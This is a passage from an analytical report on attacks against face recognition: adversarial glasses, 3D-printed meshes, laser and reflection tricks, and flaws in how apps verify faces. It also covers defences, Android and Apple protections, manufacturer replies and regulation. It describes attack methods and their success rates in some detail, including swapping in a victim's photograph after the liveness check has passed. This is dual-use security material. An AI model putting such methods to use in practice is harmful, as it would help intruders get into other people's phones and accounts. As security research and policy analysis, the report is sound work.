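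According to the researchers, both phones had colour and depth cameras, and both access-control systems also had infrared cameras. The researchers don't say which of the four codes belonged to the phones. S-1 was most likely an access-control system, because they could load victims' pictures into it in batches and read similarity scores, and a phone's lock screen allows neither. If so, the phones are two of the other three devices, which means one phone accepted at least six pairs in ten and the other at least three.

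Ten pairs are still a small sample, so three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between 7 and 65 per cent. The researchers do not report how many attempts each pair made, or whether face unlock used the phones' depth cameras. It may not have, because some phones have a depth camera on the back for photography. If it did, AT3D is the first evidence in this line of work that a computed pattern can open a depth-sensing phone. Such a pattern might still not open an iPhone, because Face ID also checks an infrared image.

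### A stronger test on fewer phones

The AT3D tests are better evidence about products in use than RealAI's demonstration of January 2021 in almost every respect except the number of phones. RealAI apparently enrolled only one face, and it did not report failed attempts or describe the sensors. *Towards Effective Adversarial Textured 3D Meshes on Physical Face Recognition* appeared at CVPR, a peer-reviewed conference, and reports failures as well as successes. The team tested many pairs of people, chose the ten pairs for the last three devices at random, and published its code.

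The results also affect how to interpret the perfect score of 2021, because on each of the four devices the same kind of printed piece worked for some pairs of wearer and owner and failed for others. On S-1, 17 of the 50 pairs failed at the matching stage alone. The choice of pair can evidently decide the outcome, so a test with a single pair can produce a perfect score or a complete failure on similar phones.

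The two tests are not independent, since RealAI took part in both. The 2023 team also had funding from Alibaba and from research programmes that Tsinghua runs jointly with the phone makers Huawei and OPPO. The funding gave at least some manufacturers a chance to learn of the weakness early, but it is also a reason for another group to repeat the work.

AT3D is less convenient for a thief than RealAI's glasses, which needed paper, scissors and a frame. It requires a colour 3D printer that can reproduce the look of skin, and a new print for every pair of attacker and owner. The expense makes more sense for getting through a door that protects something valuable than for unlocking a stolen phone.

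### One computation for two checks

AT3D gets past liveness detection because of how the object looks, and its computation does not include the liveness model. In *Adversarial Attacks on Both Face Recognition and Face Anti-spoofing Models*, Fengfan Zhou, Qianyu Zhou and colleagues (2025) attacked face recognition and liveness models at the same time. Their method, reference-free multi-level alignment, so far works only on digital images.

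The program minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

λ_f · L_f + λ_g · L_g

The recognition loss L_f falls as the face gets closer to the target's embedding, and the liveness loss L_g falls as the liveness score rises. With equal weights, the loss with larger values dominates. Suppose that brightening a pixel lowers L_f by 0.10 and raises L_g by 0.02. The program will brighten the pixel, even if 0.02 is a large increase for L_g. The method therefore resets the weights in every round, according to how far each loss has fallen.

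Two further steps help the picture transfer to unseen models. In the recognition model, the program matches the target's features at several layers of the network as well as in the final embedding. In the liveness model, it runs a short trial to find whether raising or lowering an inner layer's values makes the face look more alive, then shifts the values in that direction. Copying the inner values of one live photograph instead tends to overfit to that photograph.

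The researchers tested 1,000 pairs on three recognition models and two liveness models, IADG and AMEL. The eight older attacks in the comparison targeted only recognition models.

| Share of pictures that | Eight older attacks | Joint attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fooled the recognition model | 21–44% | 56–61% |
| Passed IADG | 2–5% | 94% |
| Passed AMEL | 2–3% | 41% |
| Fooled recognition and passed IADG | 0.5–1.5% | 53–59% |
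| Fooled recognition and passed AMEL | 0.5–1.2% | 27–29% |

The AMEL rows are the better guide to how the attack would perform against an unknown system. The researchers used IADG as their substitute model in a related experiment, so the 94 per cent probably comes from a model that the program could examine. Against AMEL, 1.2 to 1.5 per cent of pictures passed both checks with the recognition improvements alone. Adding the liveness loss raised that to about 14 per cent, and balancing the two losses roughly doubled it.

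The older attacks' very low success rates overstate the difficulty for someone wearing printed glasses, because every attack in this experiment started from a spoof image, such as a photograph of a print or a screen, which a liveness model should reject even unaltered. A person wearing a patch starts with a live face. The attacks alter the whole picture but change each pixel only slightly, so the changes would probably be lost in printing. For now, an attacker would have to feed the pictures into the system behind the camera. The experiment shows that a liveness model is a neural network with the same kind of weakness as the recognition model it protects, and that one picture can exploit both.

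### Lasers, lamps and reflections

Some researchers tried to avoid using a printed object, because liveness detection is designed to catch prints. In *The Invisible Polyjuice Potion*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024) at the University of Kansas describe an attack called Agile, in which a small infrared laser built into a pair of glasses points at the camera. The camera's lens turns the beam into a bright spot surrounded by rings, which blurs the face and adds red to the image.

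A strong beam hides the face from detection, and a weaker one can make the system mistake the wearer for someone else. In a trial against a database of 1,000 people, each of 15 attackers matched at least one person. A phone usually has one enrolled owner, however, so an attacker would have to match that person to unlock it.

Impersonating a chosen person was much harder. The team picked five targets at random and had all 15 attackers try 190 laser settings on each, or 2,850 combinations per target. The numbers of successes were 0, 22, 17, 6 and 0, so even for the easiest target less than 1 per cent of combinations worked. A spot with rings has few features to adjust, and it can't add the shape of another person's eyes.

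Wang, Liu and colleagues first simulated the laser to select promising pairs of attacker and target, together with a narrow range of settings. They report success rates of up to about 80 per cent within eight seconds for attacks prepared in this way. In the version with full information, the attacker knows the recognition model, the camera and the database, and can send whichever accomplice suits the target best. A thief trying to unlock one phone with their own face has none of these advantages. All the experiments took place in a laboratory, mainly against open-source models, although the team also reports successful tests on commercial ones.

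Related devices change the light on or around the face. *Adversarial Camouflage* describes ProjAttacker, which projects a computed 3D mask onto the attacker's face. *Omni-Angle Assault* introduces UVHat, a hat with ultraviolet lamps. Its program simulates lamps on the curve of the head and finds the best distances, powers and wavelengths by trial and error, without access to the target model.

Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026), in *Ghost Attack*, revived a nineteenth-century stage trick in which an audience sees an actor's reflection in an angled sheet of glass. They placed glass between a face and a phone camera, with a tablet lying flat below it. The camera saw the face through the glass and the tablet's picture of another person reflected in it:

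captured image = (1 − R) · face + R · reflected face

R is the share of light that the glass reflects, about 9 per cent here. The reflected face therefore has to be about ten times as bright as the real one for the two to contribute equally. That was the highest ratio the researchers tested.

They report that the attack defeats matching and liveness detection at the same time, but their figures support a weaker conclusion. The highest acceptance rate was 33 per cent of video frames, on ArcFace, but most of those frames matched a third person who appeared in neither picture. The reflected person matched in at most 9.3 per cent of frames on any of the five models, at a threshold loose enough to accept one stranger in 20.

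A more basic problem with the liveness figures is that the "real" faces were photographs on a laptop screen. The three liveness models accepted 80 to 96 per cent of the frames with a reflection and 90 to 95 per cent of those without one, although such models are supposed to reject a face on a screen. Two of the three accepted a slightly lower share of frames when the reflection was present. Fitzsimmons and Czajka argue that human subjects would not have changed their main conclusions, but these models were so permissive that the test can't show whether the glass trick would fool a better one. The test also included no sensor that measures depth with structured light, as Face ID does.

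*Intentional Electromagnetic Interference Attacks on Facial Recognition* (2026) has a similar limitation. In that study, electromagnetic interference disturbed a phone camera while it photographed images of 50 people's faces, again on a laptop screen.

Leonenkova and colleagues tested their smartphone-screen attack on live volunteers. They also added a web interface where a user can upload a photograph and receive personal patterns, which are only for dodging.

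### Defences against shaped patches

The simplest defence against a printed piece of face is to ask its wearer to do something. AT3D distinguishes this cooperative liveness detection from silent detection, which judges the face as it is, and concentrates on the silent kind because it is convenient and widely used. A request to blink should defeat any print that covers the eyes, and a request to smile or frown might loosen a rigid piece or expose its edge. A nod would be less useful, since Face3DAdv computes its patterns for a moving head. Requesting an action also slows the unlock, which phone makers have good reason to avoid.

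Another approach is to train the detector on the new objects. The AT3D team suggests that its meshes could serve as training data but reports no experiment. *Diffusion-Driven Deceptive Patches* (2026) describes adversarial patches made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and a forensic method that detected them well, though detecting patches from one's own generator is an easy test. *IPG* (2025), a paper on patches in general, describes a comprehensive defence as still out of reach, partly because patches can appear in so many places.

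*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) exploits the fact that a patch has to work from every angle, whereas the system can choose its viewpoint. The defence uses a first view of the face to choose the next viewpoint, then combines the views before making a decision. The patch may still fool it on the first view, but as views accumulate, similarity rises between pictures of the same person and falls between pictures of different people.

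The researchers tested the defence on simulated 3D faces wearing glasses computed with the Face3DAdv method. This is a fairly demanding test, because those patterns are meant to survive a change of view. The defence did better than JPEG compression, smoothing, and adversarial training with covered faces. It also did better than two methods that find and erase the patch, even after those two had been trained on patches made with expectation over transformation. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (2025) extends the approach with reinforcement learning.

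For a phone to see a face from several sides, the user would have to move the phone or turn their head, as many people already do when they enrol. The 2024 face tests were simulations with glasses that changed only the colours of the face. AT3D would be harder to defend against, because a solid piece of another person's face keeps a consistent shape from every side.

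## How phone makers, platforms and app developers responded

Huawei, Honor, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo and Apple do not appear to have responded publicly to RealAI's January 2021 demonstration. Kang's news item quotes only RealAI, and there is no known record of RealAI warning the manufacturers privately or of any of them releasing a patch because of the glasses.

The companies may have responded even though no public response has been found. The accounts of the test do not name the 19 phones, so no manufacturer had a public accusation to answer. Companies often handle security reports in confidence, and they can replace a recognition model in an ordinary update without explaining why. A short statement on a Chinese social network could also have disappeared since 2021.

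Other researchers did contact manufacturers. IOActive (2022) notified all the parties affected by its photograph tests on five Android phones.

### Published fixes for face unlock

Apple has publicly fixed a weakness in Face ID at least twice. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2021/VULN492* (2021) reproduces Apple's security notice for iOS 15, dated 20 September 2021. According to the notice, a 3D model made to look like the owner might get past Face ID. The affected phones ranged from the iPhone X to the iPhone 12, including the iPhone 11, which RealAI's glasses had failed to unlock eight months earlier. Apple responded by improving its neural networks for detecting spoofs.

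Apple credited the discovery to Wish Wu of a security laboratory at Ant Financial, which also took part in the June 2021 paper on adversarial patches. But a model of the owner's face is more like Kneron's masks than like a computed pattern, and Apple's notice does not mention RealAI. The US government's vulnerability database entry, NVD's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021), adds no technical detail.

Apple fixed the same kind of problem again in iOS 17, and NVD's *CVE-2023-41069* describes it in almost the same words as the earlier entry. Apple can evidently strengthen Face ID through software. The two entries suggest that measuring depth alone did not stop a sufficiently good copy of the owner's face.

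Recorded Future (2023), a company that tracks security threats, describes CVE-2023-5801 as a flaw in the face unlock module of EMUI and HarmonyOS, Huawei's phone software, that lets hackers bypass the identity check. The description would fit an attack with printed glasses, but that requires having the phone in hand, and the scoring formula gives such flaws a severity of at most 7.6 out of 10. This one scored 9.1, so unless someone scored it wrongly, the fault was probably in the software around the recognition model.

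### Warnings on the screen

Manufacturers have commented in more detail on photographs. Which? asked them for comment after its tests in 2023 and 2026. The table combines the answers in Which?'s 2023 press release with those Speight reports. A dash means the source gives no information for that company.

| Company | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honor | No reply by publication | Photographs, videos or silicone masks can trick 2D systems; "Pro" models with 3D recognition suit banking |
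| Motorola | No reply by publication | Face unlock is mainly for convenience; a PIN, password or pattern protects better |
| Oppo | No reply by publication | No comment |
| Xiaomi | No reply by publication | – |
| Vivo | 2D recognition is an elementary security measure, and the setup text says so | – |
| Samsung | The fingerprint reader gives the highest level of authentication | – |
| Nokia | Its own tests found no problem; apps cannot use the feature | – |
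| OnePlus | – | Users must read a notice about the risks before they turn the feature on |
| Fairphone | – | Apps cannot use the feature for payments; the company is reviewing its warnings |
| Nothing | – | No comment |

None of the companies promises in these replies to make existing phones resist being unlocked with a photograph. Most describe 2D face unlock as a convenience and refer the user to a stronger method.

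Phone brands differ in whether they warn users that face unlock can be fooled. Which? considers a warning adequate only if it appears prominently during setup and mentions photographs or lookalikes. Speight reports that Xiaomi gave a warning on 26 vulnerable models tested between 2023 and 2025, and Samsung on nine. Motorola and OnePlus together had 27 vulnerable models without an adequate warning. OnePlus disputes this assessment because its compulsory notice says that face unlock is less secure than a fingerprint and that a similar-looking person or object might occasionally fool the camera.

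Phone makers' warnings about face unlock did not begin as a response to RealAI. Before Android sorted biometrics into three classes, a version of the Android Open Source Project's rules already required manufacturers to explain the risks if a system accepted more than 7 per cent of spoofs. The usual wording describes adversarial glasses poorly, because Vivo and OnePlus warn about people who look like the owner, while someone in patterned glasses may look nothing like the owner to a human observer.

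### What each Android class allows

Android's rules limit what a thief can do after fooling face unlock. They sort biometric systems into three classes by how often the systems accept spoofs and how well the phone protects the data. The Android Open Source Project's *Biometrics* explains that all three classes may unlock the screen. The classes differ mainly in what apps may do with the result.

The limits in the next table come from the Android 17 rules published by the Android Open Source Project. Level A and Level B are grades of attack object, and in the biometric industry's usual grading, Level B objects take more time, skill or equipment to make than Level A objects.

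| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Former name | Convenience | Weak | Strong |
| Highest spoof acceptance rate overall | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Level A objects | 30% | 20% | 7% |
| Level B objects | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Any single kind of object | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| May unlock the screen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| May confirm identity in apps | No | Yes | Yes |
| May release an app's cryptographic keys | No | No | Yes |
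| Longest time before the phone requires the PIN or password | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| PIN or stronger biometric after 4 idle hours or 3 failures | Yes | Yes | No |

A banking app can store a cryptographic key in protected hardware and set the phone to release it only after a biometric match, which must come from a Class 3 system. The app then uses the key to prove to the bank that the owner approved a transaction.

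Google told Which? in 2023 that people in Britain could use Google Wallet to make contactless payments of up to £45 without unlocking the phone, but that larger payments required a Class 3 biometric or another secure method. A thief who gets past Class 1 face unlock therefore can't use that match to approve a larger payment, but can still read messages and email. Speight points out that access to email often allows someone to reset passwords for other accounts.

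The time limits particularly hinder attacks with printed glasses. A thief who starts only after stealing a Class 1 phone has four hours to find a photograph of the owner, compute the pattern and print it. In 2016, computing the pattern alone took Sharif's team more than four hours.

The spoof limits themselves are generous. Suppose a Class 1 phone accepts 30 per cent of attempts, the most that the rules allow, and each attempt is independent. The chance of at least one success in three tries is

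1 − 0.7³ ≈ 0.66

Class 3 phones are exempt from the three-failure rule and may allow up to 20 mismatches before requiring the PIN. At a 7 per cent acceptance rate, 20 independent tries would have about a 77 per cent chance of at least one success. Repeated tries are not independent, so the real chance is probably lower, but the 7 per cent rate for a single attempt is still not the overall chance of losing the phone's contents.

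An average can also hide a weakness to one kind of object. Suppose a laboratory tests six kinds equally often, four at Level A and two at Level B. A phone rejects five kinds every time but accepts the sixth, a Level B mask, in 40 per cent of attempts. Its acceptance rate is 20 per cent for Level B and 6.7 per cent overall, so it can still qualify for Class 3. Android strongly recommends, but does not require, that a Class 3 system accept no single kind of object more than 7 per cent of the time.

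Biometric Update's *Biometrics pros school Google on Android PAD specs* reports that some specialists consider Google's top class, "strong", too lenient. It allows systems to accept up to 7 per cent of spoofs, and the critics want a limit closer to 1 per cent. Google answered that manufacturers choose which class to build into their phones, but it did not address the 7 per cent limit. It told Which? much the same in 2023, adding that manufacturers are responsible for meeting the requirements.

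### What the tests behind a class include

The framework is older than RealAI's demonstration. Google (2018) introduced the spoof acceptance rate with Android 8.1, but according to the Android Open Source Project's *Measure biometric unlock security*, manufacturers have had to measure it for Class 1 systems only since Android 13, released in 2022. In January 2021 a manufacturer could therefore sell a phone with basic face unlock without having run this test. Nothing in the document connects the change with RealAI.

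The test covers printed photographs, photographs and videos shown on a screen, and 3D-printed masks. Testers first look for the conditions in which each object most often fools the phone by varying the light, bending the prints, moving the object around the phone in ten-degree steps, and trying faces of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. They then measure the acceptance rate at the phone's weakest point. An independent laboratory has to do the testing, as Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication vs AI threats* explains.

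Android's test is more demanding than holding up a picture once, so it is puzzling that Which? found photographs opened many phones "easily and repeatedly". Even Class 1 phones are allowed to accept any one kind of object in at most 40 per cent of attempts. Some of the phones Which? tested may have launched with older versions of Android. Differences between the faces in the two tests might also explain part of the gap, since Android's rate is an average over at least ten people. Sampling error also makes results near a limit less certain. With the margin of error that Android recommends, a phone that measures 7 per cent could have a true rate between 2 and 12 per cent.

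The test does not cover printed glasses. Android's remark that such patterns are unproven against depth-based systems does not justify leaving them out for phones with 2D face recognition, since RealAI had reportedly unlocked such phones with a pattern in 2021. For depth-based systems, the nearest evidence is the 2023 AT3D test on two phones with depth cameras, though face unlock on those phones may not have used the cameras.

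Android's rules for testing spoofs are also hard to apply to adversarial glasses, because an object counts as a valid spoof only if the phone would accept it with liveness detection switched off. A good portrait of the owner nearly always meets this condition, but adversarial glasses meet it only for some pairs of wearer and owner. To include the glasses, Android would need to test many pairs and count the failures instead of treating them as invalid tests.

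### How an ordinary camera reached Class 3

Android's Class 3 requires low error rates and a secure path from the camera to the decision, but no particular sensor. Google used this freedom with the Pixel 8 in October 2023. Rakowski (2023) announced in *Meet Pixel 8 and Pixel 8 Pro, our newest phones* that the phone's face unlock met Class 3, the highest Android class, and would work with compatible banking and payment apps. The Pixel 7's face unlock had been in Class 1, according to Biometric Update's *Pixel 8 boasts improved biometrics with Face Unlock*.

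Android Central's *Why the Pixel 8's Face Unlock upgrade is a big deal* notes that both phones have a single front camera of a similar kind, and that Google credits the upgrade to advances in machine learning. 9to5Google suggests that software could estimate depth using the camera's dual-pixel autofocus. Each pixel has two halves that receive light through opposite sides of the lens, producing two slightly shifted images. The size of the shift depends on distance, so software can estimate depth by comparing the images. The two viewpoints are only millimetres apart, so the result is likely to be much coarser than a map made with projected infrared dots. 9to5Google does not establish that face unlock uses this information.

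To keep the data secure, the rules also require Class 2 and Class 3 phones to match faces in an isolated part of the system, such as a protected area of the processor, and to prevent the main operating system from inserting a false image. On phones with a single colour camera, other software may read the camera's images, for instance to show a preview during setup, but must not be able to alter them. The rules strongly recommend liveness detection but do not require it, although a 2D system could hardly reject 93 per cent of photographs without it.

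The Pixel 8 also passed Which?'s photograph test. Neither that test nor Android's includes printed glasses, so their effect on the phone is unknown. A liveness check this strict would probably be hard to pass with flat glasses like those from the June 2021 paper. The result is harder to predict for the shaped glasses of 2022, because they passed a commercial check that had rejected the flat ones. If any pattern worked, the consequences would be worse than on the phones RealAI tested, because the face match that unlocks the Pixel 8 can also approve a payment.

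Few other manufacturers have gone back to measuring depth, although RealAI's Zhang Xudong called for more 3D recognition in March 2021. Several Android makers tried it in the late 2010s, but most gave it up, according to TechRepublic's *Leak Hints at Google Testing Face ID-Style Unlock for Pixel 11*. The sensors added cost and needed larger cutouts when buyers wanted thin borders, and fingerprint readers became the usual secure option. Google dropped depth sensing too. The Pixel 4 used a dot projector and two infrared cameras, but the Pixel 7 relied on its ordinary camera alone, according to 9to5Google.

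Google may return to infrared light, mainly because its present system does not work in the dark. Leaks in 2026 described an infrared face unlock system called Project Toscana. Biometric Update's *Google face unlock upgrade may miss Pixel 11 launch* reports a later leak suggesting that the system would not be ready for the Pixel 11. Google announced that phone on 12 August, according to iFixit's *Google Pixel 11*. Apple has moved in the other direction with the iPhone Duo, which has camera-based face unlock with limits much like those of Android's Class 1.

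### Apple's account of Face ID

Current iPhones with Face ID use depth and infrared images to recognize the owner, who can also use Face ID to approve payments and sign in to apps. According to Apple's security guide, the camera sends signed images to the Secure Enclave, a separate area of the processor that stores the enrolled data and does the matching. Apps receive only a pass or fail result, so a malicious app can't read the similarity score and use it to improve an adversarial pattern step by step.

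Apple also limits how long a thief can use Face ID. According to Apple's support page, an iPhone requires the passcode after a restart or 48 hours without an unlock, as well as after five failed matches. The owner can also disable Face ID remotely by marking the phone as lost. A thief therefore has more time to prepare an object for an iPhone than for a Class 1 Android phone, but has to get past many more checks.

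Some of the protections depend on the owner and the phone's settings. Apple puts the chance of a false match with a random stranger at less than 1 in 1,000,000, but the chance is higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. The attention check switches off automatically when a blind user turns on the VoiceOver screen reader during setup.

On the iPhone 12 and later, Face ID can also recognise people wearing face masks. With the mouth and jaw covered, the match has to rely more on the area around the eyes, which printed glasses alter. Apple gives the same 1 in 1,000,000 figure for a random person unlocking the phone in this mode, which always checks the user's attention, but acknowledges that the mode increases the risk from close relatives. The iPhone 11 that resisted RealAI's attack in 2021 does not support this mode, so that result does not show how well the mode would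 resist printed glasses.

These are Apple's own descriptions, and they do not include a spoof acceptance rate comparable to Android's.

### Flaws in how apps check faces

RealAI also reported fooling the face checks in apps, which usually work separately from face unlock. When a banking app uses Face ID or Android's own biometric prompt, the phone compares the face with the enrolled owner's. Other apps take a picture and send it to a company's server, which compares it with a reference photograph. With these apps, an attacker can use their own phone and modify its software freely.

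*Understanding the (In)Security of Cross-side Face Verification Systems in Mobile Apps* (2023), by Zhang, Ye and colleagues, was the first large study of this second arrangement. The team, from Fudan University and Johns Hopkins University, collected 43,422 Android apps in May 2021, four months after RealAI's announcement. They used software to search the apps' code and privacy policies for signs of face verification, and found 2,213 apps that appeared to use it. These made up 6.9 per cent of the apps from Xiaomi's store but only 0.6 per cent of those from Google Play, so the problem was concentrated in China. The researchers checked 100 candidates by hand and got the face check to run in 89.

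Most developers had not written the check themselves. About 95 per cent of the apps used at least one of 14 software kits from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu, SenseTime and Megvii. Alibaba's kit was in 475 apps. This supports Zhang Xudong's warning that one attack could work on many apps, although apps with the same kit may use different settings or server models.

The researchers assessed four properties of the apps: whether the phone's software was trustworthy, whether the images really came from the camera, whether the liveness result was reliable, and whether the server matched the same face that had passed the liveness check. Most of the apps, including WeChat and Alipay, were vulnerable to at least one of four attacks.

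Several apps, including an insurance app with 240 million users, had a flaw that an attacker could exploit even if the recognition model were perfectly resistant to adversarial examples. The attacker passed the liveness check with his own face, then replaced the picture on its way to the server with a photograph of the victim. The liveness model correctly detected a live person, and the recognition model correctly matched the photograph to the victim, but the server did not check that the two results belonged to the same face.

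Zhang and colleagues reported the flaws to the companies and to China's national vulnerability database, which issued 14 entries and named one of them the most valuable vulnerability of 2021. WeChat's first repair failed, and it took three rounds of fixes and new attacks to fix the flaw. By the time the paper appeared, the companies had fixed every flaw it described. The evidence of a response is much clearer here than for RealAI's glasses, probably in part because a faulty procedure has a definite fix.

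Wang, Luo and Lau, a separate team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, reached a similar conclusion in the same year. In *The Living Dead*, they examined 18 Android software kits for face recognition and found insecure design or implementation in 11. CUHK (2023) announced the result that October. The team also found that finance apps were the main users of such kits and that most of these apps included an insecure one.

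Some apps check liveness on the phone partly because it requires sending less data. A phone that does the check itself and uploads only the result sends one to three images, compared with about 100 when the whole video goes to the server. This is faster on a weak connection and annoys users less, but it relies on a phone that the attacker may control. In some kits, a modified phone could lower the liveness threshold or shorten the list of movements the user had to perform. Other kits encrypted the liveness result but did not tie it securely to the picture. The Hong Kong researchers blame both the kit makers, who left insecure options available, and the developers who built the kits into apps badly. They call for an industry standard.

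Phone makers have taken part in some of the work on app security. Ban's *Consolidate Privacy and Security* describes the "payment-level" liveness detection that Huawei offered developers at its 2021 conference, though the date alone does not show that Huawei was responding to RealAI. In 2024 张武 presented work on secure cameras for IIFAA, a Chinese industry alliance whose founders include Ant, Alibaba and Huawei and whose specifications cover more than 900 phone models. The work aims to stop attackers from feeding deepfake video into an app in place of the camera's images. That would block the modified phones used in the invoice fraud that 兰 reported in 2021, but not printed glasses, because the camera would be sending a genuine recording of a person wearing them.

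## How regulators and standards bodies responded

No known law, regulation or official statement cites RealAI's phone demonstration, but regulators have issued many rules on face recognition since January 2021, and some are indirectly relevant to printed glasses. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for the Security Management of Facial Recognition Technology Applications* (2025) mainly protect people from companies that collect their facial data. China's mandatory door-lock standard, listed in Code of China's *Technical requirements for lock safety* (2025), covers intruders who use photographs and masks. Of the main texts, only the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples, and its rule on them does not apply to the kind of face check that unlocks a phone.

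| Measure | Year | Main concern | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supreme People's Court interpretation | 2021 | Privacy and consent | Yes |
| Chinese rules on product vulnerabilities | 2021 | Security flaws of every kind | Yes |
| Chinese standard on face recognition data | 2022 | Mainly privacy | No |
| Chinese face recognition measures | 2025 | Privacy and consent | Yes |
| Chinese door-lock standard | 2026 | Spoofing in general | Yes |
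| ISO/IEC 30107-3 | 2017, revised 2023 | Spoofing in general | No |
| FIDO biometric certification | 2018 | Spoofing in general | No |
| NIST presentation attack tests | 2023 | Spoofing in general | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | 2024 | Adversarial attacks, among others | Yes, for high-risk systems |

### Privacy and consent in Chinese law

The Supreme People's Court issued its interpretation on face recognition in July 2021, six months after RealAI's announcement. It tells judges how to decide civil cases about face data. Article 2 lists conduct that infringes a person's rights, such as unlawfully scanning customers in shops, hotels or stations, or processing a face without the separate consent the law requires. Under Article 10, if a property manager makes face recognition the only way into a housing compound, a resident who objects can demand another reasonable method.

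The interpretation does not address whether a system can tell the owner from a copy. But when the court presented the text to the press, its vice-president, Yang Wanming, mentioned criminals who had passed face checks with animated identity photographs and issued false invoices. This matches the invoice fraud that the Xinhua Daily Telegraph had reported in March 2021, which involved no computed pattern.

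The Personal Information Protection Law, passed in August 2021, required the Cyberspace Administration to draw up specific rules for face recognition. The agency and the Ministry of Public Security issued the resulting 2025 Measures, which took effect on 1 June 2025. China Daily's *Facial recognition concerns addressed* (2025) presents them as a response to growing privacy concerns. In *New Rules on Facial Recognition Released*, WANG (2025) reports that an agency official pointed to the security of face data and strong public attention.

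Article 10 of the Measures extends the duty to offer an alternative beyond housing compounds. If another method can serve the same purpose, a company may not make face recognition the only way to verify identity. It must offer a reasonable and convenient alternative to anyone who refuses, unless other national rules provide otherwise. The August 2023 draft, described in Akin Gump's *Cyberspace Administration Publishes Draft Policy on Facial Recognition* (2023), went further and would have required companies to prefer a non-biometric method wherever one could do the same job. *China* (2025), a note by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the agency later changed the draft partly to avoid restricting the technology excessively.

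An alternative method gives the customer a choice, but it does not by itself keep an attacker out. Suppose a customer signs in to a banking app with a password because she distrusts face recognition. If the app still accepts her face, an attacker with printed glasses will choose the face check instead. She is safer only if the company turns off that check for her account or also requires the password, and the Measures require neither. The duty to offer an alternative changes little for phones, because every phone with face unlock also accepts a PIN or password.

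Article 8 requires face data to stay on the recognition device unless the law or the person's separate consent allows a company to send it over the internet. Face unlock usually works this way already, but apps that send a picture to a server need a legal basis for doing so. Article 14 requires encryption, access controls, intrusion detection and similar protection for face data. None of these measures would stop an attack with printed glasses, because the attacker doesn't need to steal data or break into a server.

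Article 9 requires a company to assess, before using face recognition, whether its protective measures are effective and proportionate to the risk, and to repeat the assessment after a major security incident. A regulator could interpret this duty as covering resistance to spoofing. But the Measures mention neither spoofing nor liveness detection, and a company could reasonably conclude that the assessment concerns leaks and misuse of data, which the article lists.

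The Measures also exempt research and development. Laboratories can therefore keep using volunteers' faces to compute patterns for the glasses without meeting these requirements, although other privacy laws still apply.

### Reporting a weakness that has no simple fix

China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products took effect on 1 September 2021. A manufacturer that learns of a flaw must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days and repair it promptly. Researchers may not publish the flaw before the manufacturer offers a fix, unless they first assess with the manufacturer whether early publication is necessary and report to the authorities. They also may not exaggerate the danger, release tools made to exploit the flaw, or pass unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the manufacturer.

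The rules do not specify whether a recognition model that accepts a computed pattern has a vulnerability. They did not apply to RealAI's announcement, which came seven months before they took effect. RealAI had nevertheless withheld the names of the phones and the algorithm, which is part of what the rules now require.

Waiting for a fix before publishing would be harder than it was for the app flaws that the Fudan team reported, because it is unclear when this flaw would count as fixed. A phone maker can train a model to reject one pair of glasses without knowing whether the next pair will work. Requiring the model to reject all such glasses could delay publication indefinitely, while a looser standard would let the manufacturer close the case after blocking only the pattern that researchers had shown it.

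### Voluntary Chinese standards

Two Chinese national standards on face recognition are older than the demonstration. GB/T 37036.3, on mobile devices, dates from 2019. GB/T 38671, on remote face recognition systems, dates from 2020 and already included liveness detection. Both are voluntary, as the prefix GB/T indicates; mandatory standards have the prefix GB alone.

GB/T 41819, published in October 2022, covers the security of face recognition data, chiefly how companies collect, store and use it. The GB/T 41815 series of 2022 and 2023 brings the international framework for testing presentation attacks into Chinese standards. GB/T 42888 of 2023 covers security assessment for machine-learning algorithms in general. Its subject is the closest of these to adversarial examples, but it is not a physical test with a person in front of a phone.

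### Door locks that opened for a photograph

Chinese authorities and consumer associations have tested face recognition on door locks and published the results. Sixth Tone's *China’s ‘Smart Locks’ Are Vulnerable to Hackers, CCTV Reports* describes an investigation by China's State Administration for Market Regulation, probably in early 2019. The investigators could compromise around 15 per cent of 40 leading models, and opened some of the face recognition locks with photographs. The investigation began after videos spread online of people opening locks in unusual ways, such as with a small device that emitted an electromagnetic pulse.

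Other early tests concentrated on cards, fingerprints and passwords. According to Sixth Tone's *China’s ‘Smart Locks’ Not So Smart After All, Report Says*, the China Consumers Association examined 29 locks and found security risks in half of those with fingerprint readers. The consumer associations of Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei tested 38 locks, including 14 models whose sellers advertised a check for live fingers. A fake fingerprint opened all 14, according to the news report *智能门锁比较试验 超八成可用假指纹解锁*. An advertised liveness check, for faces as well as fingers, may therefore mean very little unless it is independently tested.

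In April 2026 the same three associations tested 30 models from 20 brands. *入户门消费投诉逐年攀升* (2026), a promotional article for a door manufacturer, reports that 13 had security risks. The OECD's *Smart Locks' Facial Recognition Vulnerabilities Exposed in China* reports that photographs opened three of the 30. Copied key cards opened 12, according to SAYS's *Some Smart Locks In China Can Be Unlocked Using Just A Photo*. If the three counts describe the same test, at least two models could be opened both ways, since 12 and 3 add up to two more than 13.

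Three of the 30 locks failed, or 10 per cent, far below the share of phones that fail in European photograph tests. However, the accounts omit how many of the locks had face recognition. If only ten did, for example, the failure rate among them was 30 per cent. The accounts also omit the quality of the photograph and the number of attempts.

Wei Mingran, deputy director of a Chinese smart-home testing centre, blamed manufacturers that lower the recognition threshold so that the door opens faster. If he meant the threshold for matching a face to the owner's, his explanation is incomplete, because a good photograph of the owner would usually pass a strict threshold too. A loose threshold for liveness, the check that a real person is present, would explain how a photograph could open the door. A manufacturer that loosens both thresholds for speed exposes its customers to adversarial glasses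 as well as photographs.

### A mandatory standard for locks

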